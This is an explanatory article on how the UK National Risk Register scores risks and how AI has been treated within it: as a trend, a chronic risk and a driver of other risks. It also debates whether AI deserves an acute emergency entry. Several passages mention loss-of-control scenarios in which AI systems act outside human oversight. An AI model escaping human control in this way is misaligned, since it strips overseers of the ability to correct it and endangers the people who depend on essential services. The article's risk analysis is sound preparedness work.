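# AI in national risk registers and government assessments of catastrophic risk

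## What is a national risk register, and how does it score a risk?

A national risk register is a government's published list of serious national risks, each usually scored by likelihood and impact. Emergency planners use it to decide what to prepare for, and how much. The UK has published editions of its National Risk Register (NRR) since 2008. The July 2026 edition covers risks ranging from heatwaves to terrorist attacks, 95 in total according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology* also uses scenarios scored for impact and likelihood.

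Officials now have to fit artificial intelligence (AI) into this risk assessment process, which they built around emergencies such as floods, epidemics and attacks. Whether AI fits depends a lot on how the process works, and the UK government has published enough of its method for readers to follow a risk from first proposal to final score.

### What the register is for

The NRR is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), a classified assessment that government departments and local emergency planners use. The *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is intended for risk and resilience practitioners, including businesses and voluntary organisations, according to the UK government's publication page. Households get advice from a separate website.

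The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) acknowledges that no assessment can identify every possible risk. So the government plans for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties, contaminated ground or the loss of essential services. Stockpiles and specialist teams are useful whatever caused the emergency. Each scenario in the register is there partly because it represents others like it.

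Much of the preparation happens locally. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 obliges the main responders to assess local risks. England's 38 Local Resilience Forums, regional partnerships of emergency services, councils and health providers, write local Community Risk Registers. Planners in Lincolnshire worry about North Sea surges, and those in Surrey about Heathrow and Gatwick. Some smaller areas also have their own registers, such as the Hillingdon Resilience Forum's *Multi Agency Community Risk Register* in west London.

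A national risk register differs from a national security strategy, which is a statement of policy. In a strategy, ministers describe the world as they see it and set priorities, without having to quantify anything. The UK's current strategy, for example, describes an era of "radical uncertainty". That may well be right, but planners can't use that description to decide how large a vaccine stockpile should be.

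Intelligence threat assessments are narrower than a risk register because they cover adversaries' intentions and capabilities, not hazards such as floods. The National Crime Agency, for instance, publishes a yearly assessment of serious and organised crime that draws on intelligence from British and foreign partners.

UK officials mainly score harm inside the UK, even when the event happens abroad. Studies of global catastrophic risk are much broader and cover risks of harm severe enough to damage human well-being across the world. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, which relies on a survey of more than 1,300 experts, defines a global risk as one that would damage a significant share of the world's GDP, population or natural resources.

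### Choosing a risk and writing its scenario

Each risk has an owner, usually a government department, which assesses its likelihood and impact. Not every departmental worry gets through. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has published an internal methodology paper from an earlier edition of the NSRA, and it contains the entry rules of the time:

- The event had to count as an emergency under the 2004 Act or pose a serious threat to national security.
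- Officials generally needed evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of it happening in the next year. For an attack, they needed credible evidence that someone had the intent and the capability, and that the UK was vulnerable.
- The harm had to be large enough to make the response a major challenge.
- The scenario should not duplicate the consequences of another entry.

A department that wanted to add a risk submitted a rationale with supporting evidence. A cross-government steering group then asked whether the scenario had consequences that no other entry captured, whether it was much more likely than entries with similar consequences, and how adding it would affect contingency planning. The group rejected some candidates because they were too improbable or too small to concern central government, and others because there was not enough evidence to assess them. Such evidence is hard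 to provide for any risk without a history. The group kept rejected candidates under review for a later round.

Since the 2022 assessment, officials have included only acute risks in the NSRA. An acute risk is a discrete, time-bound event, such as a major fire, that needs an emergency response. A chronic risk is a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The government classes AI and antimicrobial resistance as chronic risks, which it assesses separately in its Chronic Risks Analysis. At every NSRA update, the owners of acute risks must show how chronic risks interact with theirs. A risk driver has no entry of its own but makes listed risks more likely or more harmful, as climate change does with floods and wildfires.

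Once a risk is included, its owner writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst plausible version of the risk after leaving out highly unlikely extremes. The owner must base it on evidence such as intelligence reports, datasets or historical precedent, and can consult scientists, industry and other departments. All owners use the same standard because scores would not be comparable if one department described a worst case and another an average one. The scenario is for planning, and the government says explicitly that it is not a prediction of what is most likely to happen.

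### Scoring likelihood

The likelihood score is the percentage chance that the reasonable worst-case scenario happens at least once within the assessment horizon. That horizon is five years for non-malicious risks, such as accidents, disease and bad weather, and two years for malicious ones, such as terrorism and cyber attacks. Both horizons were two years until the 2022 assessment, when officials lengthened the non-malicious one because they felt they could judge those risks confidently further ahead. They kept the malicious one at two years because such threats can change much more quickly.

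| Likelihood score | Chance within the horizon, 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | over 25% |

Each step up is roughly a fivefold increase in likelihood. The top band is wide, running from a one-in-four chance to near certainty. The government says this is because all the risks in the NSRA are relatively unlikely events, so the scale needs most of its detail at the low end.

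Officials estimate the percentage for a storm or an industrial accident from data, modelling and expert analysis. Attacks are harder to estimate because they depend on what people decide to do. The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of UK emergency planning, explains in its *Risk assessment methodology* that assessors weigh the attackers' intent, their capability and the target's vulnerability. They then convert the result into a percentage using the scale British intelligence analysts use to attach numbers to phrases such as "highly unlikely".

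Comparing scores across the two horizons can be slightly misleading. A 10% chance over five years and a 10% chance over two years both score 4, but if the chance is the same every year, the first is about 2% a year and the second about 5%.

### Scoring impact

Officials assess impact on seven dimensions: human welfare, behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Human welfare includes deaths, illness, injuries and evacuations, behaviour includes levels of public outrage, and essential services include hospitals, food and banking. Officials score each dimension from 0 to 5, depending on the scope, scale and duration of the harm.

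In the *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) the UK government gives example thresholds for three of the indicators, unchanged from 2023 (the overlaps between casualty bands are in the original):

| Impact score | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | millions of pounds |
| 2, limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | tens of millions |
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | hundreds of millions |
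| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | billions |
| 5, catastrophic | over 1,000 | over 2,000 | tens of billions |

On these indicators, "catastrophic" begins at more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties or a cost in the tens of billions of pounds. The 2026 edition seems to keep the same scale. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* (2026) describes a new scenario, a cyber attack on data centres, that is rated "moderate". It gives the range for that rating as up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions, which matches the table.

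The government combines the seven scores into one but has published little about how. In 2015, when there were only five dimensions, officials took the mean, as the UK government explained in its *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*. An average can hide a severe consequence, since a risk with a 5 for deaths and a 1 on the other four dimensions would score 1.8. In the 2023 and 2025 editions, the government wrote only that it combines the scores. Its 2026 guide adds that the overall score is "driven by the most severe consequences" across the seven dimensions, so one very high score should now count for more than it would in a plain average.

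### Expert challenge and the matrix

Specialists from industry, charities, academia and other parts of government review the risk owners' entries for gaps, uncertainties and inconsistent scoring. For the 2022 assessment, the government set up groups on particular themes, such as cyber risks, and on particular kinds of impact, such as damage to essential services. Another group looked only at how the scenarios would affect vulnerable people. The exercise involved hundreds of experts and about 25,000 pieces of data.

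Officials also give each score a confidence rating, which reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and any outside events that could change the assessment. In the individual entries, lines extending from the plotted dot show the uncertainty.

The two final scores place the risk on a five-by-five matrix. Both scales are logarithmic, so moving up a box multiplies the likelihood or the harm. Under the earlier internal method, officials coloured the matrix from green to red. A red risk was likely to need its own plan, while generic plans were enough for risks of limited or moderate impact. Catastrophic risks now get extra attention from "catastrophic risk boards", which the Cabinet Office co-chairs with the lead departments, according to a UK government update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry. The Cabinet Office has also written a central operational plan for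 each catastrophic risk, with indicative thresholds for when it would take over the response itself.

The method scores each event separately. Under the earlier internal rules, risk owners noted which other risks might share a cause with theirs, as a storm and a river flood do. They also noted which might make theirs worse, as heavy snow would worsen a fuel shortage, but they did not score the combinations. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee criticised the government's plans on similar grounds in *Are we ready?* (2026).

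Officials used to redo the whole assessment periodically, but they now reassess risks as the evidence changes. The 2025 register was the first public edition to draw on this rolling process.

### The pandemic entry from start to finish

Pandemic is number 56 in the 2026 register, and the Department of Health and Social Care is responsible for it. Before 2023, its reasonable worst-case scenario was an influenza-like illness. After COVID-19, officials rewrote the scenario as a more generic pandemic, but they still assume a respiratory disease because they think that kind is the most likely. The entry also has to cover "disease X", the World Health Organization's term for a pathogen not yet identified.

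In the pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill. In the 2025 edition, 4% of people with symptoms need hospital care and 2.5% die. In a population of about 67 million, 33.5 million people would fall ill, 1.34 million would need hospital care and roughly 840,000 would die. The entry itself gives the last two totals. The emergency stage lasts at least nine months. The UK government was still using these totals in a pandemic strategy of March 2026.

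These figures rest on the strong assumption that neither changes in public behaviour nor government measures slow transmission. The figure of 840,000 deaths therefore helps officials plan the size of the response, but it is a poor guide to how many people would die if that response worked.

A pandemic is a non-malicious risk, so officials assess its likelihood over five years. They put it at 5–25%, a score of 4, which is about 1% to 6% a year if the chance stays constant. The government calls this likelihood "High" in its 2026 guide, but the same range is "highly unlikely" on the intelligence yardstick. Both labels can probably be true, since a one-in-ten chance is high compared with other risks on the register but low in ordinary speech.

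The pandemic's impact is easy to score because the deaths alone are about 840 times the catastrophic threshold. Its overall impact score is 5. The top band has no upper limit, so a disaster with 1,100 deaths would also score 5 for deaths. On the matrix, the pandemic is in the same box as a failure of the water supply.

The 2025 entry also lists what the country would need, including disease surveillance, contact tracing, tests, protective equipment and plans for managing excess deaths. The 2026 guide advises businesses to plan for long staff absences. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) gives planners more detail on health threats and also covers the next five years.

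### What the public version leaves out

The 2023 edition was the first to follow the structure and content of the NSRA, and the government says it now withholds information only for national security or commercial reasons. It seems to have withheld little from the pandemic entry. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published a page from the internal version, which gives the same hospitalisation and fatality rates as the public one.

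Officials group the most sensitive attack risks by theme and plot each group at the average likelihood and impact of its members. Conventional attacks on infrastructure, for example, appear as a single point, so readers cannot tell how bad the worst of them is. Some risks have an entry but do not appear on the matrix. In 2025 these included an attack on a NATO ally and a conventional attack on the UK. The government also acknowledges in the 2026 guide that it does not publish or individually list some highly sensitive areas. A risk's absence from the NRR is therefore weak evidence that officials have not assessed it.

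## Where has the UK placed AI since 2023, beside pandemics, war and power failure?

The UK government has mentioned AI in or alongside every National Risk Register (NRR) since 2020, but it has never given AI a likelihood or impact score there. AI therefore has no rank relative to a pandemic, a war or a power failure. The government treated AI as a background trend in 2020 and classed it as a chronic risk in 2023. Since July 2025, its fullest public account of AI risk has been in a separate document that has no scores. Between editions, officials have changed which harms from AI they describe and which emergencies they connect to it.

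### 2020: a long-term trend

The matrix in the UK government's *National Risk Register 2020 edition* (2020) had 38 entries, none of them AI. AI appeared in a passage on long-term trends, which also covered quantum technologies, climate change, geopolitics and an ageing population. The government expected AI and quantum technologies to change how the economy works and how people do their jobs, and thought much of this change might be beneficial. It did not connect AI to any particular emergency, and it stated that it was not assessing the likelihood or impact of the trends.

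Antimicrobial resistance was an exception in 2020, when the government described it as a trend but also put it on the matrix for the first time. Serious and organised crime was on the matrix too, so a slow-moving problem could still get a score that year.

### 2023: a chronic risk, or something close to one

The government published the next edition of the National Risk Register on 3 August 2023. It listed 89 risks, up from 38, as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, noted in its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023*. AI still had no entry. The new restriction to acute risks also removed antimicrobial resistance and organised crime from the matrix.

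Press reports of the change were slightly inaccurate. *Climate change dropped from government risk register* (Owen, 2023) listed AI and climate change among the risks the government had dropped, but neither had a score in 2020. Tech Monitor (2023) reported that AI was in the register for the first time, which overlooks the earlier passage on trends.

There was certainly more about AI than before. In the UK government's *National Risk Register 2023 edition* (2023), AI comes up in three places:

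- In the foreword, Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, wrote that technologies such as AI were bringing opportunities and "a number of risks".
- In the text on chronic risks, the government called AI another risk it was examining, with implications "spanning chronic and acute risks". It gave two examples. AI could increase harmful misinformation and disinformation, or it could reduce economic competitiveness "if handled improperly".
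- AI also had a box of its own, next to boxes on climate change, antimicrobial resistance and organised crime.

The box contains little about the risks themselves. The government acknowledged "a range of potential risks" and uncertainty about how transformative AI would be, but most of the text is about policy, including a planned global summit on AI safety and a new central function to monitor AI risks. The AI box contains no figures, while the other three each contain at least one: 1.2°C of warming in the UK, 7,600 UK deaths a year from antimicrobial resistance, and at least £37 billion a year lost to organised crime.

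The wording also leaves AI's category slightly open. The government discussed AI under chronic risks while accepting that some of its effects would be acute, so officials seem to have seen the difficulty with the "chronic" label from the start.

Darren Jones, then an opposition Labour MP, complained that the register "barely mentioned" AI and that ministers didn't know what to do about it. He wanted the prime minister to set up an AI sub-committee of the National Security Council. Three years later Jones, by then Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, presented the 2026 register to Parliament.

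### January 2025: less text, and a classified analysis

The UK government shortened its public text on AI in the *National Risk Register 2025 edition*, published on 16 January 2025. It kept the 2023 paragraph word for word, including the two examples, and cut the box. The new foreword covered disorder, extreme weather and the global CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, but not AI.

The government added a table of 26 chronic risks, including "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence (AI)" under the theme of technology and cybersecurity. The analysis behind the table was still classified, so for almost six months the public could see that AI was on the list but not why.

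The government also listed eleven changes to the register's entries since 2023. Two were new scenarios for cyber attacks, one on health and social care and one on transport. The government did not attribute any of the changes to AI in that list.

### July 2025: the Chronic Risks Analysis

The UK government released a public version of its *Chronic Risks Analysis* (CRA) on 8 July 2025. The CRA's four-page entry on AI is by far the most detailed treatment of the subject in any of these documents.

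The CRA works very differently from the register. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science decided that estimates of probability and impact were less useful for systemic, long-lasting risks. They reviewed the literature and had government and academic experts challenge it. They then drew on existing scenarios and workshops about the future, and mapped which chronic and acute risks were likely to affect each other. The AI entry therefore has no likelihood, impact score or reasonable worst-case scenario. It separates the short term from the longer term but doesn't define either in years.

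The government defines AI as "machines performing cognitive functions like learning, reasoning, decision-making, and problem-solving". The entry focuses on frontier AI, meaning highly capable models that can do a wide range of tasks. The government writes that rapid advances pose "enduring challenges": AI outpacing safety measures, misuse, and disruption to society and the economy.

The list of present and possible harms includes biased decisions, deliberate corruption of training data, breaches of privacy and copyright, disinformation, fraud, child sexual abuse material, help for cyber attackers, higher energy use and greater global inequality. Officials also consider how automation could affect public finances, since income tax receipts would fall if fewer people had jobs.

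Much of this evidence was old for such a fast-moving subject. Eight of the entry's fourteen footnotes cite work from 2023 or earlier. To show what AI can do, officials cite a 2023 government paper and list generating content, passing exams and making images from text. The entry does not mention AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

Officials give three examples of vulnerabilities. Biased data could make AI especially harmful to vulnerable groups. Jobs with repetitive tasks, such as those in finance and insurance, are easier to automate. Progress in AI may also increase the risk of cyber attacks and make it easier for new attackers to start.

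The UK's main mitigation for AI risk is the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. The others are an NHS programme on AI in health care and the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced in 2024 to improve cyber resilience.

Officials think that in the short term AI-enabled disinformation could increase mistrust of government, the media and technology companies, especially among people who have lost jobs. They also think easier access to AI, particularly open-source models, could help less sophisticated attackers. They are unsure how many jobs AI will displace or create over the longer term. They also say countries could enter an AI arms race, which would make it harder to agree on how to manage misuse.

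**Links to other risks.** The entry ends with a map of seven connections, only two of them to acute risks:

| Linked risk | Type | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack | acute | help design biological weapons |
| Cyber attack | acute | make attacks more sophisticated |
| Serious and organised crime | chronic | make gangs more effective and harder to detect |
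| Fraud and illicit finance | chronic | make fraud more convincing and automate it |
| Disinformation and misinformation | chronic | produce more convincing false content |
| Harm to vulnerable people | chronic | cause harm through biased data and job losses |
| Dominance of global technology companies | chronic | concentrate power further |

Both links to acute risks involve someone using AI in an attack. The government does not link AI to any of the accidents or system failures in the register, such as a technological failure at a major bank.

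Officials also don't follow up on the first challenge in their definition, that AI could outpace safety measures. None of the vulnerabilities, trajectories or links is about what would happen if it did. The AI pages describe no loss-of-control scenario, in which AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily regain control. But in a written answer of February 2026, available in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis told an MP that the science department keeps a separate AI risk register, which includes such scenarios.

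The timetable is also odd, because AI is probably the fastest-changing of the 26 chronic risks, yet its main public assessment could go four years without an update. Officials now update the acute risks in the NRR whenever the evidence changes, but they describe the CRA as a snapshot and promise a new one only before the end of this Parliament, which could last until mid-2029.

### July 2026: new digital risks, and AI as an influence on them

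The UK government published the current register on 14 July 2026. The accompanying guide lists "technology and AI" among seven areas that the government says needed additional focus. The government still classes AI as a chronic risk and refers readers to the 2025 CRA for the method, but it also says it monitors how "current and emerging AI capabilities" affect the risks in the register. Its example is more concrete than the 2023 line about competitiveness: AI can automate cyber attacks, making them faster, more efficient and easier for newcomers to launch.

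Jones, a minister, similarly told Parliament that AI "offers new ways for criminals to carry out cyber-attacks", and also huge opportunities (Defence Online, 2026). In a resilience paper from the same day, the government went slightly further, writing that frontier AI had already increased the speed and scale of attacks, according to MLex's *AI, cybersecurity at center of UK resilience plan* (2026).

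Five of the new entries concern digital systems:

- a cyber attack on data infrastructure, such as data centres
- a cyber attack on water infrastructure
- a cyber attack on police systems
- a national disruption to data infrastructure
- a "digital resilience failure", based on lessons from the CrowdStrike outage

The three cyber attacks all have a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The other two have the same likelihood but a significant impact. The magazine gives the digital resilience failure a likelihood from 1% to over 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic, so officials seem very unsure about it.

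A sixth new entry, on interference in the democratic process, is partly digital because it covers attacks on election infrastructure and a worsening online information space. The other additions are disruption to the criminal justice system and accidental damage to the gas transmission network. None of the eight new entries is about AI, although Defence Online counted seven entries rather than eight.

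In the guide, the government also names AI, alongside climate change and reliance on global supply chains, as an example of the chronic risks that owners of acute risks must take into account. In October 2025 Jarvis told Parliament that reviewing the register already included "considering" longer-term trends that could change a risk's likelihood or impact, according to Parallel Parliament's *Climate Change* (2025). The 2026 wording is stronger because it makes each risk owner responsible for producing evidence.

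The scores so far show no clear effect of AI. Cyber attacks on infrastructure had a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact in 2023, 2025 and 2026, even though the government believes AI is making attacks faster and easier. The likelihood band is wide enough to hide a large increase, the entry has been an average of several scenarios, and defences may have improved, any of which could explain the unchanged scores. Still, a planner who looked only at the matrix would not know about the change the government describes.

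### The 2026 scores

The table below gives scores from the 2026 guide's matrix. The scores for CBRN and cyber attacks cover two years, and those for the pandemic, water, power, digital failure and flooding cover five years.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 5–25% | 5, catastrophic |
| Water infrastructure failure | 5–25% | 5, catastrophic |
| National power outage | under 5% | 5, catastrophic |
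| CBRN attack, larger scale | under 5% | 5, catastrophic |
| Digital resilience failure | 5–25% | 4, significant |
| CBRN attack, medium scale | 1–5% | 4, significant |
| Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies | 1–5% | 4, significant |
| Flooding (coastal, river and surface water) | 1–5% | 4, significant |
| Cyber attack on infrastructure | 5–25% | 3, moderate |
| CBRN attack, smaller scale | 5–25% | 2, limited |
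| AI | no score | no score |
| Climate change | no score | no score |

Officials mainly score harm inside the UK, and the nuclear miscalculation scenario is about other countries' weapons, which helps explain why it is rated low compared with a water failure.

Some of these positions are also quite new. Water failure was in the lowest impact row in January 2025 and is now in the highest. The government says further analysis found much more serious effects on essential services than expected. The estimated likelihood of nuclear miscalculation fell from 5–25% to 1–5% over the same period. Positions in the register are therefore current judgements that can change a lot in eighteen months, sometimes because officials have looked at a risk more closely.

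The table covers war only partly, because a conventional attack on the UK and an attack on a NATO ally still have no position on the matrix, although the government counts both among the most significant risks. AI has neither a position nor an entry, and it isn't on the guide's list of the most significant risks, which the government bases on likelihood and impact.

Climate change isn't on the matrix either, so a missing score doesn't mean officials think a risk is small. But the register has entries for many of the ways climate change does harm, including floods, heatwaves, droughts and wildfires, and officials can sometimes quantify its contribution. The guide includes an Environment Agency estimate that 6.3 million properties in England are at risk of flooding, and that the number could rise to 8 million by 2050 because of climate change. For AI, the guide has a sentence about cyber attacks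 and no comparable figure.

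## Should AI be listed as a long-term trend or as an emergency?

The UK government lists AI as a chronic risk. Since 2026 it has also required the owners of acute risks to take AI into account, which makes AI a risk driver. Critics want the government to add at least one acute scenario in which AI itself causes the emergency. Officials already combine these options for other risks. The disagreement is mostly about whether an AI emergency would need anything that existing plans lack.

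### The case for the chronic label

The UK government removed chronic risks from the National Risk Register (NRR) to make it more usable for emergency planners, as the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register* explains. A council's emergency planner can prepare shelters for a flood but can do little about biased hiring software or falling income tax receipts. Many of the AI harms that worry officials are chronic and spread across jobs, crime, public trust and competition between companies. The remedies are mostly laws, regulation and training. The government wrote in 2023 that chronic risks also need a robust response, but that this tends to come from changes in strategy, operations or policy.

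A separate AI entry also seems less necessary when governments plan for consequences that different emergencies share. If a faulty AI system cut off a city's electricity, its hospitals would need generators, just as they would after a storm. A separate entry would lengthen the register without necessarily improving that preparation. Jackson (2026) argues more broadly in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core element of national AI strategy.

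Officials also have a reason not to score AI in the Chronic Risks Analysis (CRA). A likelihood score needs an event that either happens or doesn't within a set period. "AI disrupts the job market" has no start date, and some disruption is almost certain, so planners would learn very little from a likelihood score of 5. This argument is convincing for jobs, bias and privacy, but much weaker for the sudden failure of a particular AI system, which would have a start date and could be over within days.

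### What the CRA does instead of scoring

The UK Government used a literature review, workshops about the future and a map of connections between risks instead of scores. The review mainly supports the description of each risk as it stands today. Officials used the map to build scenarios that combine several risks, which policymakers can use to test their plans.

The CRA also includes instructions for organisations that want to repeat the exercise. A group picks several chronic risks, possibly at random so that members rely less on their preconceptions, and writes short scenarios in which the risks combine. It keeps the most challenging scenario and maps its consequences on a "futures wheel", a diagram with rings for 2–3, 3–5 and 5–20 years ahead. The group then lists possible interventions and chooses its top three.

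In the government's example, advances in AI-designed ransomware make cyber attacks more frequent and more severe. Firms try to hire more defenders, but a skills shortage leaves many firms exposed.

The CRA's method is good at finding connections that the NRR's matrix misses, and it avoids the need to invent a probability. But the ransomware example includes no number of firms, duration or estimate of harm, so a planner couldn't use it to work out how many specialists to keep on call. Ministers also can't use the CRA to decide whether AI deserves more money than, say, plant pests.

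### The case for treating AI as a driver

AI often does harm through risks that are already in the register, such as cyber attacks. The officials who own the cyber attack entries know the networks, the attackers and the defences, so they are probably better placed than a separate AI team to judge how much difference AI makes. Assessing AI within existing entries also avoids counting the same attack twice, once as a cyber attack and once as an AI incident, and those entries already have scores and plans.

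The weakness of treating AI as a driver of other risks is that it is considered only through the entries for those risks. The owner of the rail accident entry can consider faulty AI in signalling, and the owner of a banking entry can consider faulty AI in payments, but neither has to consider what happens if the same model fails in railways, banks and hospitals at the same time. The new entry on digital resilience failure fills part of this gap, because officials based it on the CrowdStrike outage, in which one faulty update disrupted many sectors at once.

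### The case for an acute entry

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) listed ten areas for improvement in the 2023 register. The first was that AI was missing from the acute risks, even though the government had acknowledged that AI's implications were both chronic and acute. CLTR said the acute effects could include making accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation worse.

All three examples are about AI worsening another risk, so the 2026 rule for risk owners addresses much of the original objection, at least on paper. The government has met CLTR's other requests less well. CLTR wanted a named department or team to own each risk, deadlines for mitigations, and an assessment of chronic risks that looked 15 to 25 years ahead and included extreme ones. The CRA's AI entry has no named owner or deadlines, and officials describe the CRA's mitigations as examples that may not represent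 current policy.

Later arguments for treating AI as an emergency go further by calling for new government powers. According to Whittaker, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, CLTR published a report in September 2025 on the UK's readiness for AI security incidents, such as disruption to critical infrastructure or misuse by malicious actors. The report warned that the government lacks the emergency powers it would need, TIME reported. CLTR wanted officials to be able to compel technology companies to share information and to restrict public access to AI models during an emergency.

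Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) at RAND, a US policy institute, also want emergency response protocols, specifically for incidents in which people lose control of an AI system. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, they argue that failures of advanced models could spread through essential services and infrastructure. In a similar argument about the United States, The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, says governments have playbooks for cyber attacks on infrastructure but almost none for AI. California, New York and the EU now require companies to report AI incidents, but The Future Society objects that "reporting is not response".

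These proposals are the best reply to the argument from common consequences. Generators and field hospitals help with the harm, whatever caused it, but they don't stop the cause. Officials can't stop a storm, but in an AI emergency they might need a foreign company to withdraw a model within hours, even though thousands of British organisations were using it.

In 2023 the government explained that it gives a risk more than one scenario if the scenarios would have substantially different impacts or "require significantly different planning". Coastal, river and surface water flooding, for example, are separate entries, although all three flood homes. By the same standard, an AI failure that responders could contain only by controlling access to a model seems to deserve its own scenario. Supporters of adding one would still need evidence that such a failure is likely enough to include.

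### What the label changes in practice

The UK government plans for every risk in the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) through a lead department. According to *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*, a UK government document, that department is responsible for identifying the risk and making sure that arrangements for planning, response and recovery are in place. The NSRA covers only acute risks, so this commitment doesn't extend to AI as a chronic risk.

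*The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a Cabinet Office progress report, describes how officials then use the written worst case. They compile National Resilience Planning Assumptions from the scenarios and use these assumptions to judge whether the country's 23 response capabilities are good enough. In 2026 a dedicated team challenged those judgements for the first time. Officials have also assessed local forums' capabilities for evacuation, flooding, excess deaths, cyber incidents and other emergencies.

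Some acute risks get much more than this. Exercise PEGASUS, the largest pandemic exercise in UK history, brought together national departments, devolved governments and local forums over three main days, and its initial findings informed the pandemic strategy of March 2026. Being in the register doesn't guarantee an exercise on that scale. The Cabinet Office is also setting up independent panels to examine plans for the highest-impact crises, and ran a pilot in December 2025.

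| What planners get | Acute risk | AI as a chronic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lead department | one for every risk | none named in the CRA, though the science department keeps an AI risk register |
| Written worst case | yes, with scores | none in the CRA, though the science department has loss-of-control scenarios |
| Planning assumptions | a national set, based on worst cases | instructions for writing one's own scenarios |
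| Local capability checks | for many kinds of emergency | indirectly, through cyber and other checks |
| Exercises | for some risks | workshops recommended in the CRA |
| Stockpiles and specialist teams | shared across risks, with some for particular ones | shared ones only, unless another entry requires more |

The same departments do give AI some attention. In an update on its resilience framework, the UK government (2024) described working with lead departments to prevent risks from materialising, and mentioned chronic risks ranging from climate change to AI. The Cabinet Office's progress report also covers AI, under longer-term challenges. It mentions risks to the economy, jobs and social trust, followed by a commitment to "continue to explore the challenges", which is much vaguer than a plan that someone is responsible for carrying out.

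The lack of a named lead could matter most in the first hours of an emergency. The science department knows the most about AI, but the health department would be responsible for hospitals and the Treasury for banks. If an AI failure affected both hospitals and banks, the Cabinet Office might have to decide who was in charge while the failure was still spreading.

### How climate change and antimicrobial resistance compare

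Climate change is the clearest example of a risk labelled as both a long-term trend and an emergency. Ministers deal with emissions and adaptation through long-term policy, while emergency planners prepare for the heatwaves and floods that climate change makes worse. According to the UK government's 2026 guide, the heatwave scenario has a 1–5% chance of happening within five years and would have a significant impact. In June 2026 the temperature reached 37.3°C in Suffolk and forecasters issued a red heat warning. Responders could act without first working out how much of the heat was due to climate change.

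Antimicrobial resistance has a looser connection to the acute list. The government explained in 2023 that more people would die of secondary bacterial infections during a pandemic if antibiotics stopped working. The register also has an entry for outbreaks of emerging infectious disease, with a 5–25% likelihood and a significant impact. But the 2026 guide's examples of such outbreaks are Ebola and hantavirus, which antibiotics don't treat. Resistance could make pandemics and outbreaks deadlier, but neither entry is mainly about a resistant infection.

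Officials list terrorism, cyber threats, animal diseases and plant pests both as chronic risks in the CRA and as acute risks in the register. The 2023 register had four scenarios for animal disease, including foot and mouth disease and avian influenza. So the chronic label isn't by itself a reason to deny AI an acute entry.

At present the government treats AI more like antimicrobial resistance than like climate change, in that AI can worsen other emergencies but no entry is mainly about it. Officials can define a diffuse problem as an event, as they did in 2026 with interference in democracy. Infosecurity Magazine notes that this entry also covers harassment of candidates and voters. For digital failure, the CrowdStrike outage gave them a precedent. An equivalent AI disaster would make an AI entry easier to write, but waiting for one would be a poor way to prepare for it.

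### What an acute AI entry would have to specify

Attacks that use AI already fit under cyber or CBRN attacks, so an accident is probably the better candidate for a new entry. For example, an update could introduce a fault into an AI model that hospitals, banks and councils all rely on. Officials could put this scenario in the NRR or in a more detailed register for AI. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) is already a register of this kind for health, with its own reasonable worst-case scenarios.

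An emergency entry would first need a trigger, and *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) offers one. A company would have to write a "national security case" for a frontier model before deploying it. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident, and the company would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. This threshold is deliberately low, and many incidents would harm nobody. Planners would therefore need a second, higher threshold for starting an emergency response, such as the loss of an essential service in several regions.

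Next, officials would have to list the affected systems and find out which of them could keep working without the model. They would need information that companies hold, including which services share a supplier. A hospital might contract with a software firm without knowing whose model the software uses.

Duration is harder to specify for AI than for a flood. The government's worst case for river flooding lasts two weeks, with electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks. A faulty model could give plausible but wrong answers for a month before anyone noticed. An AI scenario would need separate estimates for the time before detection and the time from detection to repair.

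The harm would have to fit the register's existing scale. If a fault killed 300 people through wrong advice about medicines and cost banks £3 billion, it would score 4 for deaths and 4 for economic harm. A loss-of-control scenario would probably need several versions, since Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes between deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. The Cabinet Office is reviewing how the NSRA handles multiple scenarios and plans to apply the lessons starting in 2027, which might make such an entry easier to add.

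During recovery, staff would need to work by hand while they found and corrected the model's wrong decisions, and someone would have to certify that the model was safe to reconnect. The AI Security Institute could do some of the testing, but the entry should specify who makes the decision. It should also cover models that anyone can download, because withdrawing the official version would leave other copies running.

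## How do registers count AI within cyber, biological and disinformation risks?

AI has no entry of its own in the UK's National Risk Register (NRR), so it counts only when the owners of other risks change a likelihood or impact score because of it. Treating AI as an amplifier of other risks works best for cyber attacks, where officials have published a lot of evidence about AI. The approach is harder to apply to biological weapons and elections, and it misses harms that no existing entry describes.

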